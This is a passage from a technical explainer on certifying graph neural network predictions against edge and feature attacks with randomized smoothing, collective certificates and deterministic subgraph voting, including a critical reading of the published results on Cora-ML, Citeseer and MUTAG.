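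The theory relies on noisy copies of nearby inputs being hard to tell apart, but rounding leaves a trace of the original input in the noisy copy, so the certificate fails. Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between the usual certificates and a corrected version that needs only a fair coin for the ordinary image classifiers they tested. Edge noise should avoid this problem altogether, since every entry of a noisy graph is exactly 0 or 1, with no further digits to hold a trace.

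Voráček and Hein also point out that the base classifier must not depend on its earlier inputs and outputs. A program that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards would pass certification and then change its answer. If the random seed is fixed, an attacker who knows it can look for a graph on which those particular noisy copies give a misleading vote, so the operator should choose an unpredictable seed after receiving the graph.

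### Thousands of certificates from the same noisy graphs

Each node's certificate can be wrong with probability up to *α*, so a whole graph may contain some false certificates. For the 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML, the expected number is at most about 28 at *α* = 0.01 and 3 at *α* = 0.001. It can be lower because the bounds are conservative, and a bound that is slightly too high gives a false radius only if it crosses a threshold.

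This hardly matters for a statistic such as certified accuracy, since 28 nodes are 1% of the graph. Cohen and colleagues found the effect negligible for small *α*. But it matters to someone who wants to rely on every certificate at once.

The errors also tend to occur together because all the nodes get their votes from the same noisy graphs. Suppose two posts are labeled "fake" because of one suspicious account. If the noise keeps that account's shares unusually often, both posts get too many "fake" votes. In the most extreme case, all 2,810 certificates fail together in 1% of runs and none fail in the other 99%. The expected number of failures is still 28, but an operator who finds one false certificate has reason to doubt all the others.

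Dividing *α* by the number of nodes, *N*, as well as by the number of classes ensures that all the certificates are true together with probability at least 1 − *α*. This follows from the union bound, which holds even if the failures are not independent.

The table shows the price for Cora-ML with seven classes, *α* = 0.001 and noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.6.

| | Guarantee for one node | Guarantee for all 2,810 nodes |
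|---|---|---|
| Allowance per bound | 0.00014 | 0.00000005 |
| Lower bound after 1,000 unanimous votes | 0.9912 | 0.9833 |
| Deletions tolerated after 1,000 unanimous votes | 7 | 6 |
| Unanimous votes needed to certify 7 deletions | 629 | 1,192 |
| Graphs needed to certify 2 deletions in half of runs, if the top class has a true probability of 0.83 | about 19,000 | about 41,000 |

When the guarantee covers the whole graph, a node with a unanimous vote is certified against one fewer deletion than when it covers that node alone. Drawing 1,192 graphs instead of 1,000 would make up the difference. A node with a divided vote needs about twice as many graphs as it would for a guarantee of its own. The extra sampling seems small for a guarantee that covers 2,810 nodes instead of one.

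The operator has to count every node tested, not only those that receive a certificate. Picking the 50 nodes with the best votes and dividing *α* by 50 would ignore the role of chance in which nodes had the best votes.

### Certifying two million pixels

Image segmentation has the same problem on a larger scale. A segmentation model assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, and a street scene in the Cityscapes dataset has about 2.1 million pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, considered certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius. A single unstable pixel, such as one on the border between two objects, would then leave the whole image without a useful certificate.

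Their method fixes the radius in advance and allows individual pixels to abstain:

1. Choose a threshold *τ*, such as 0.75. This determines one radius for the whole image.
2. Pick a candidate class for each pixel from a small batch of noisy images.
3. Draw a second batch, used for all the pixels, and compute a p-value for each one. The p-value is the chance of getting at least the observed number of votes if the candidate's true probability were only *τ*.
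4. Correct the p-values for the number of pixels. Return the candidate class where the corrected test succeeds, and abstain elsewhere.

With probability at least 1 − *α*, every returned label is then stable within the common radius.

This works with few samples because *τ* is far below the vote share of a typical pixel. For one pixel, 89 votes out of 100 are enough to establish a probability above 0.75 at *α* = 0.001. Dividing *α* by 2.1 million raises the requirement only to 98 votes.

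Fischer and colleagues mostly used Holm's correction, which is never worse than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with *α*/*N*, the second with *α*/(*N* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. To see why this is safe, suppose *m* pixels should abstain. When the procedure reaches the first of them, it has passed at most *N* − *m* others, so it compares that pixel's p-value with at most *α*/*m*. By the union bound, the chance that any of the *m* pixels has a p-value of *α*/*m* or less is at most *α*.

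Running the model at half resolution with 100 samples and a radius of 0.17, the method correctly labelled 88% of Cityscapes pixels and abstained on 6%. The same model without smoothing labelled 89% correctly, and a model trained without noise labelled 96% correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from training on noisy images, not from correcting for two million tests. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, the method labelled 48% of pixels correctly and abstained on 9%.

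The same procedure could certify nodes against a number of edge changes chosen in advance. Holm's correction wouldn't raise the ceiling for a unanimous vote, because its first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's, but it would help the remaining nodes after many others had passed. An operator who can accept a few errors can use a looser correction, which Fischer and colleagues describe as an extension. If each test errs with probability at most 3*α*/*N*, the expected number of errors is at most 3*α*, so the chance of three or more errors is at most *α*.

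### One attacker has to choose one graph

So far, "together" has meant that all the certificates are true in the same run. A second question about many nodes is how many predictions one attack can change. This question would arise even if we knew every probability exactly.

Counting the nodes with a radius of at least *r* gives a valid but pessimistic guarantee for all nodes together. The count excludes every node whose label might change under some attack with *r* changes, even when the attacks on different nodes require different graphs. But an attacker has to choose one altered graph for all the nodes.

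Suppose ten posts each have a certified radius of 2 edge deletions, so changing a label takes at least 3. An attacker who deletes 6 edges exceeds every post's radius, so the simple count certifies none of them. But if no edge influences more than one post, the attacker can change at most two labels, so at least eight stay the same.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method uses the fact that a node's prediction in a GNN depends only on a limited part of the graph, called the node's receptive field. With two rounds of message passing, the receptive field is everything within two steps of the node. Changes outside it can't affect the prediction, so only changes inside it count against the node's radius.

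For edge deletions, let *b*ₑ be 1 if the attacker deletes edge *e*, and let *t*ᵥ be 1 if node *v* counts as lost. If *R*ᵥ is the node's own certified radius, the certificate is the answer to this problem:

minimise *N* − Σᵥ *t*ᵥ

subject to Σ *b*ₑ over the edges in the receptive field of *v* ≥ (*R*ᵥ + 1) *t*ᵥ for every node *v*, and Σₑ *b*ₑ ≤ *r*

The first condition counts a node as lost only if the attacker makes more changes within the node's receptive field than its certificate covers. The second keeps the attacker's total changes within the shared budget. The minimum is the number of predictions guaranteed to stay unchanged under any single attack.

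Solving this exactly is slow, taking up to 64 hours for edge deletions on one citation graph, even with small budgets. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractional values, such as half a deleted edge, which makes the problem a linear program that usually takes seconds or minutes to solve. This gives the attacker more freedom, so the result is still a valid lower limit. Where they could compare the two versions for edge deletions, the certified ratio differed by at most 4.3%.

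Their main result is for deleted node attributes, such as the words recorded for a paper. On Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 nodes, the average certifiable radius rose from 7.18 deletions with the simple count to 351.73 with the collective certificate. Both figures use the same smoothed GCN, so the whole gain comes from requiring the same altered graph for every node.

The larger figure, 351 deleted words, is an average over budgets for the whole graph, with more weight on budgets at which more nodes stay certified. It amounts to about one deletion for every six papers and does not mean that a typical paper can lose 351 words. An attacker who concentrated the deletions on one paper could still change its label. The certificate also doesn't identify which predictions will stay the same, since different attacks can change different predictions. The author of a particular post would still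 need an individual certificate.

The method also helps when an attacker deletes edges. When Schuchardt and colleagues allowed attacks that delete both attributes and edges on Cora-ML, half of the nodes stayed certified against up to 39 attribute deletions, compared with 6 under the simple count. The program can include further limits on the attacker. With a total budget of 1,000 edge deletions, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio.

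The advantage disappears when an attacker can add edges, because the attacker can connect any node directly to the target. Noise that adds edges has the same effect, because a random edge can bring distant nodes into the target's receptive field. Schuchardt and colleagues use noise that only deletes edges. An operator worried about false shares could still apply the deletion certificate to the observed graph. If the shares arrived after training, the certificate would give a lower bound on the number of labels they left unchanged.

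The collective certificate combines the individual radii of all the nodes, so they must all be true in the same run. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow each node an error probability of 0.01/*N*, which gives an overall confidence of 99%, and draw a million samples. With their edge noise, which deletes each edge with probability 0.4, dividing by *N* lowers the highest possible radius of a single node from 12 deletions to 11.

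*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) applies the idea to attackers who insert new nodes, such as newly registered accounts. Its noise deletes whole nodes as well as edges, and it also computes how many target predictions stay unchanged under the worst single attack. With one target node, the problem reduces to an ordinary individual certificate.

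## How strong are the certificates measured on real data?

Two groups ran the founding experiments on GNNs, but their results can't be ranked against each other. Bojchevski and colleagues mostly reported the certified ratio, which counts certified predictions whether or not they are correct, and let the attacker change entries anywhere in the graph. Wang and colleagues reported certified accuracy against an attacker who could change only the target node's connections.

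### Changing the words in a paper

The clearest figures from 2020 are for node features. In Cora-ML, each node is a scientific paper, and a binary vector with 2,879 entries records which words appear in its abstract. An average paper uses about 51 of these words. As with edges, the smoothing noise deletes each word with probability *p−* and adds each absent word with probability *p+*.

Bojchevski and colleagues trained a GCN on 20 labelled nodes per class, drew a million samples with *α* = 0.01, and averaged the certified radius over the nodes. They also tested an older scheme that hides 80% of the entries instead of flipping them. The last two columns show the largest radii a unanimous vote could reach, calculated for seven classes.

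| Noise on the words | Average radius, deletions | Average radius, additions | Largest possible, deletions | Largest possible, additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, *p+* = *p−* = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 5 | 5 |
| Hide 80% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 | 3 | 3 |
| *p+* = 0.01, *p−* = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 | 22 | 8 |
| *p+* = 0.01, *p−* = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 | 52 | 22 |
| *p+* = 0, *p−* = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 | 50 | 3 |

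Uniform noise does badly on words for the same reason as on edges. With *p+* = *p−* = 0.1, it adds about 283 false words to an average Cora-ML paper and removes only 5 of the 51 real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues chose 0.1 because it was the highest uniform setting that kept accuracy reasonable. With *p+* = 0.01 and *p−* = 0.6, a noisy paper has about 20 real words and 28 false ones, and the GCN can still classify it.

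Raising *p−* from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the number of deletions that a unanimous vote can withstand from 22 to 52, but the average deletion radius rises only from 10 to 13, so most nodes evidently don't get a unanimous vote at that noise level. Setting *p+* to zero stops the noise from adding false words and raises the average deletion radius to nearly 19. It also caps the addition radius at 3, and the average addition radius of 2.14 is already close to that cap.

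This robustness to changed words came with very little loss of accuracy. Without an attack, accuracy differed by at most two percentage points across the word-noise settings that Bojchevski and colleagues compared on Cora-ML. They also certified robustness to word changes on PubMed, which has seven times as many nodes, to show that the method scales.

### Changing the citations

Predictions are harder to certify against changed edges than against changed words. Bojchevski and colleagues compared three GNNs on both kinds of attack. Besides a GCN, they tested GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which classifies every node by its own features and then spreads these predictions along the edges. GAT had the highest certified ratio for changed words, but the order reversed for changed edges, with APPNP ahead of the GCN and GAT last.

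APPNP's lead on edges is plausible because each node keeps part of the prediction made from its own features, however its neighbourhood changes. The same design may hurt it when the attacker changes those features. Either way, an operator can't pick the most robust GNN without first deciding what the attacker can change.

Added edges were the hardest case. Bojchevski and colleagues attribute this to nodes having few neighbours. The average paper in Cora-ML has 6, so a few false citations to papers from another class can outweigh the real ones.

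The noise itself sets a second limit. Their joint test, which allows changes to both edges and words, used *p+* = 0.00002 and *p−* = 0.4 for the edges. Even a unanimous vote on a million graphs can then certify at most 2 edge additions, compared with 12 deletions. If *p+* were zero, the vote couldn't certify any additions, because a new edge would survive in 60% of the attacked copies. As these limits would suggest, additions were "especially hard" to certify in the joint test. That result is weak evidence of how a few added edges would affect the GNN in practice.

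The certified ratio for deletions improved considerably when the noise only deleted edges. A deletion certificate on the observed graph also covers false edges that an attacker has already added, so for many applications it is more useful than an addition certificate. Bojchevski and colleagues still concluded that "none of the graph models are really robust", especially to changes in structure.

### Why is the curve on Cora so flat?

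The best-known figures for edge changes look much stronger. Wang and colleagues smoothed a GCN on Cora and reported a certified accuracy of 0.55 when the attacker changes up to 5 edges, 0.50 for 10 and 0.49 for 15. They used 100 random test nodes, uniform noise of 0.3 and 50,000 samples per node.

The large sample was necessary because, with their usual 10,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 14 changes under this noise, so certified accuracy at 15 would have been zero. With 50,000 samples, the maximum is 19.

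With 100 test nodes, 0.50 and 0.49 differ by one node. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 49 successes out of 100 is about 39% to 59%, so the exact fraction is also uncertain. But all three figures come from the same nodes, and only 6 of the 55 nodes certified at 5 changes are no longer certified at 15.

These certificates require an extremely one-sided vote. Under the two-class rule, a node needs a top-class probability above 0.971 to be certified against 5 changes, 0.9945 for 10 and 0.9994 for 15. At 15 changes, no more than about a dozen of the 50,000 noisy copies can vote for another class. The noise gives an average node about 811 false neighbours and keeps only 3 of its 4 real ones. If the real citations mattered much to the GCN's answer, we would expect losing one or two of them to change more than a dozen votes.

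The certificate itself settles the point for most of these nodes. An attacker with 15 changes can delete all 4 of an average paper's citations and replace them with 11 arbitrary ones. A radius of 15 proves that the smoothed classifier would still return the same label. Information about other papers reaches the target only through its own connections, so the label can't depend on which papers it is really connected to. (The argument applies to any node with at most 15 neighbours. Replacing 4 neighbours with 4 others takes 8 changes, so a radius of 10 already covers it.)

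The noisy GCN can then use only the paper's own words, or return a default class that it gives for many papers and that happens to be right for some. Certified accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two cases. At a flip probability of 0.5, the GCN has only node features to go on, and at 0.3 it seems to have little else.

The right comparison is therefore again with a network that ignores the edges. If that network labelled more than 49% of the papers correctly, it would beat the smoothed GCN at 15 changes without any sampling. The certificate is valid either way, but it is most valuable when the classifier still benefits from the graph, and these figures don't show that it does.

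Lai and colleagues raise a further problem with the usual experimental setup, in which the test nodes are already in the graph during training. A model could memorize the clean graph and seem perfectly robust on those nodes, while its robustness on new nodes remains unknown. A fake-news detector mostly has to classify posts that appeared after training. Lai and colleagues therefore remove the validation and test nodes from the training graph.

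### Repairing the noisy graphs

The main objection to smoothing on graphs is that noise strong enough to certify many edge changes also makes the classifier inaccurate. Lai and colleagues designed AuditVotes to keep the heavy noise but repair its effects. It rewires each noisy graph using the similarity of node features, then discards votes in which the GNN has low confidence.

Heavy noise lowers the share of votes needed for a certificate. With *p+* = 0.2 and *p−* = 0.6, the two-class rule certifies a prediction against 20 added edges if the top class has more than 97.8% of the votes. With the uniform noise of Wang and colleagues, the top class needs 99.94% for only 15 changes. However, it is hard to get a correct and consistent vote from graphs with hundreds of false edges per node.

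On Citeseer, another citation graph, ordinary smoothing labelled 14.7% of the test nodes correctly without an attack, and its certified accuracy against 20 added edges was also 14.7%. Every correctly labelled node was therefore certified, as would happen if the classifier gave nearly every node the same label. Such a classifier would be right about a sixth of the time if Citeseer's six classes were equally common.

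Rewiring alone raised the accuracy without an attack to 70.9%. Rewiring and filtering together gave a certified accuracy of 72.6% against 20 added edges. The certified accuracy can be higher than the accuracy without an attack because only the second setup includes the filter.

On Cora-ML, rewiring raised the accuracy without an attack from 14% to 75%. Lai and colleagues report that AuditVotes also improves certified accuracy by 409.3% at 20 added edges. If ordinary smoothing again kept its 14% under attack, AuditVotes would certify about 71%. That is impressive for 20 arbitrary edges on a graph where the average node has 6 neighbours, but two things reduce its value.

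The first, the filter, invalidates the usual calculation, as the earlier example of a deleted share showed. The 72.6% on Citeseer therefore has no valid proof. An operator can still use the rewiring alone and certify the result with the usual calculation.

The second is again the role of node features. After heavy noise, much of the repaired graph records word similarity rather than citations. This can still help a GNN, because averaging over papers with similar words gives it more text than the target's abstract alone. But the proof covers an attacker who changes edges, and it assumes that the words are genuine. That assumption is hard to defend in a social network, where an attacker writes the fake post and controls the accounts that share it.

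With the repair, running times stayed close to those of ordinary smoothing, because all three similarity scores that Lai and colleagues tried depend only on node features. The operator can therefore compute them once and reuse them for every noisy graph. One score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. The other two are learned from the training graph.

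Lai and colleagues also ran two known attacks, Nettack and IG-attack, against their method. With up to five changed edges per target on Cora-ML, 96.7% of the predictions held. This figure is an upper limit on robustness, since an attack designed for the rewiring step might succeed more often.

Better training might also produce more consistent votes. For images, training on inputs that an attacker has altered increases the certified radius of smoothed classifiers. Bojchevski and colleagues left this kind of training for later work because the standard way of generating such inputs follows the gradient of the error, which is poorly suited to entries that can only be 0 or 1.

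### Does it help to know the network?

A second objection is that smoothing treats the GNN as a black box, which Bojchevski and colleagues call one of the method's biggest disadvantages. The certificate doesn't use the smoothness of the base classifier or the fact that neighbouring nodes often get the same label, either of which could strengthen the proof.

They also compared their method with two older certificates that, unlike smoothing, analyse the network. One, by Zügner and Günnemann, applies only to GCNs and to changes in node features. On Cora-ML, smoothing certified slightly more nodes against deleted words and fewer against added ones. The other, by Bojchevski and Günnemann, applies to models such as APPNP, whose predictions are linear in PageRank scores (a measure of how easily a random walk gets from one node to another). Smoothing certified many more of 50 random test nodes against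 edge deletions, especially at larger radii. They did not compare the two methods on added edges because the older one took more than 12 hours.

Neither comparison is entirely fair, as Bojchevski and colleagues acknowledge. The older methods certify the ordinary classifier, while smoothing certifies the smoothed one, which tends to be more robust. The older methods are also designed for attackers who can make only a limited number of changes per node, and the test removed that limit. Still, the results show that access to the network's weights doesn't guarantee a stronger certificate. These methods have to approximate the GNN because analysing all of it exactly is too difficult, and the approximation can weaken the certificate more than knowing the weights strengthens it.

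*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* relies only on the fact that the network passes information along edges. The attacker controls a few nodes and can rewrite all their features. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the attacker rewrites one neighbour of the target. That neighbour's message reaches the target in 20% of the noisy copies, so the attacker can influence at most 20% of the votes. Under the two-class rule, the prediction is safe if the top class has more than 70% of the votes.

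A node two steps from the target, connected by a single path, reaches it only when both edges survive, which happens in 0.2² = 4% of copies. The top class then needs just over 54% of the votes, however many words the attacker changes in that node.

A black-box certificate has to count every changed word. Replacing all 51 words of an average Cora-ML paper with 51 others makes 102 changes. The strongest setting in the table above with *p+* = 0.01 certifies an average of 13 deletions or 5 additions, and a unanimous vote could never certify more than 52 or 22. For this attack, the simple fact that messages follow edges is worth more than any increase in the sample size. (It doesn't help if the attacker rewrites the target itself, since that information doesn't have to cross an edge. The noise must then sometimes hide the node's features as well.)

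The same fact gives much less protection against added edges, because the attacker can connect a distant node directly to the target, and then only one edge has to survive.

### Voting over fixed subgraphs

Removing the randomness also avoids the computation that sampling requires. GNNCert, which Lai and colleagues describe and extend, divides the graph's edges into *T* groups and runs the base classifier once on each group, together with all the graph's nodes. It then predicts the class with the most votes.

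The division works as follows for each edge:

1. Join the ID numbers of its two nodes into one string.
2. Apply a hash function, which turns the string into a large number that looks random but is always the same for that string.
3. Divide the number by *T* and use the remainder to choose the group.

An edge's group depends only on its own two nodes, so adding or deleting an edge leaves every other edge where it was. One edge change therefore affects one subgraph, and at most one vote. If A has *N*_A votes and the runner-up has *N*_B, each change can at worst move one vote from A to B, so the prediction is safe against *r* changes when

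*r* < (*N*_A − *N*_B) / 2

With 50 groups and a vote of 41 to 9, for example, 15 changes leave A ahead by 26 to 24.

This certificate has no error allowance because it involves no estimated probabilities. The operator therefore doesn't need Clopper-Pearson bounds, a Bonferroni correction or a trustworthy random number generator. With 50 groups, it takes 50 runs of the GNN, while Bojchevski and colleagues used a million.

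We can compare the two methods directly on added edges, because both cover additions anywhere in the graph. Splitting the edges into *T* groups puts each edge in 1/*T* of the subgraphs, much like noise that deletes each edge with probability 1 − 1/*T*. In the table, we assume a unanimous vote and, for the random method, a sample large enough to bring the lower bound very close to 1.

| Share of edges in each copy or subgraph | Additions tolerated, random deletion | Additions tolerated, fixed groups |
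|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 |
| 2% | 34 | 24 |

Random deletion tolerates about 0.69*T* additions, and fixed groups tolerate about 0.5*T*. Random deletion tolerates more because independent noise sometimes puts several false edges into the same copy, where together they can change only one vote. An attacker who knows the fixed hash function can choose edges that fall into different groups, so that each can change a vote.

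Random deletion also has a far larger radius for deletions alone, but fixed groups have the same radius for every kind of change. An operator with 50 groups and a unanimous vote can state that any 24 changes, in any mix, will leave the prediction the same. A random scheme requires a separate check for each combination of additions and deletions.

However, the accuracy problem is the same. With fifty groups, each subgraph has about 160 of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges, or one neighbour for every nine nodes. Lai and colleagues note that such subgraphs contain too little information about each node, and that a larger *T* increases robustness but lowers accuracy, as a higher *p−* does. Gosch and colleagues found that GNNs trained on so many groups behave like networks without edges. AuditVotes can add edges to these subgraphs too. If it rewires each subgraph separately, one changed edge still affects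 only one vote.

An edge-by-edge division gives little protection against an attacker who controls whole nodes. An account with 30 shares has edges in up to 30 of the groups, and a change to its features can affect all of those votes. If the target is the altered node itself, the attacker may also be able to influence the remaining votes, because that node is in every subgraph. Li and Wang (2025) address this in *AGNNCert* with a deterministic certificate against an attacker who can change edges, nodes and features together. They criticise earlier certificates for almost always limiting the attacker to one of the three.

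*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to changes made before training. Its method, PGNNCert, also covers edges, nodes and features, and the paper reports that it clearly outperforms earlier certificates against poisoned edges or nodes. Gosch and colleagues, however, argue that dividing the data for this purpose works well for images but fails on common graph datasets, because both labels and edges are scarce.

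These findings may be compatible, because a method can certify more than its predecessors and still get little benefit from the graph. Dividing 50,000 labelled images among 50 classifiers gives each of them 1,000. A citation graph with 20 labelled papers per class has too few labels to divide among 50 classifiers, so either the classifiers share labels or most of them are missing at least one class. Poisoning certificates also guarantee something different from the certificates above, so their radii shouldn't be ranked together.

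### Whole graphs

The structure vector works just as well when the GNN assigns one label to an entire graph. The noise flips the vector's entries, the GNN votes on each noisy copy of the graph, and the radius calculation stays the same. Samples are harder to share between predictions, though, because each noisy graph now gives one vote rather than thousands.

Both founding groups tested their certificates on MUTAG, a collection of 188 chemical compounds labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Bojchevski and colleagues used *p+* = 0.2 and *p−* = 0.4 and certified a high share of the graphs against both edge additions and deletions. Such strong noise does less damage to these graphs than to a citation network. A compound averages about 18 atoms, so it has only about 150 pairs of nodes, and a *p+* of 0.2 adds fewer than 30 false bonds. The same *p+* would add more than 780,000 edges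 to the citation network Cora-ML.

Wang and colleagues measured certified accuracy instead, and got 0.45 for 5 changed edges, 0.45 for 10 and 0.40 for 15. This curve is also nearly flat, but a classifier that gave every compound the more common of the two labels would do better. It would be right at least half of the time, and no attack could change its answer. The test set was only 10% of the compounds, so small that a single compound shifts the result by about five percentage points.

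The certified ratio alone would not reveal this weakness, because a classifier that gives every graph the same label has a certified ratio of 100% at any radius. Certified accuracy measures how often the stable answer is right, but it still has to be compared with the accuracy an operator could get without the graph.

An operator can also use different noise in different parts of a graph, for example when some bonds in a molecule are chemically implausible or when the operator knows that attackers can't alter one part of a platform's network. Bojchevski and colleagues show that their calculation extends to any division of the entries into groups, each with its own flip probabilities and radius. Their joint certificate for edges and words is the case with two groups.

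The flexibility makes the calculation slower. The likelihood ratio now depends on how many changed entries the noise flips in each group, so each added group multiplies the number of regions. With ten changes per group, there are 11 regions for one group, 121 for two and 14,641 for four. The certificate also becomes a list of radii, one for each group, and an attacker can still concentrate on the least protected part of the graph.

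### Images with discrete values

The method also applies to binary data other than graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues tested it on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where each pixel is a binary entry. With *p+* = 0.1 and *p−* = 0.2, the certified ratio was much higher against deleted pixels than with uniform noise of 0.2, and about the same against added pixels. Most of a digit's image is empty, so reducing the noise on the empty pixels preserves the digit's shape, much as a low *p+* preserves a sparse graph.

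Each entry in an ordinary photograph can take more than two values. For ImageNet, Bojchevski and colleagues allowed 256 values per entry and used noise that replaces each entry with probability 0.8, choosing uniformly among the other 255 values. After the noise, an entry that the attacker changed can match the original image, the attacked image, or neither. The third possibility, which can't occur with only two values, raises the number of regions needed for *r* changes from *r* + 1 to 2*r* + 1, but the number still doesn't depend on the size of the image or the number of possible values.

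This method gives the same certified accuracies as the calculation by Lee and colleagues in a tiny fraction of the time. With 3 changed entries, the certified accuracy was 34%, compared with 22% for a faster but looser certificate. With 5, it was 24%, compared with 14%. The time saving applies only to computing the radius. The classifier still has to run 100,000 times for each new image.
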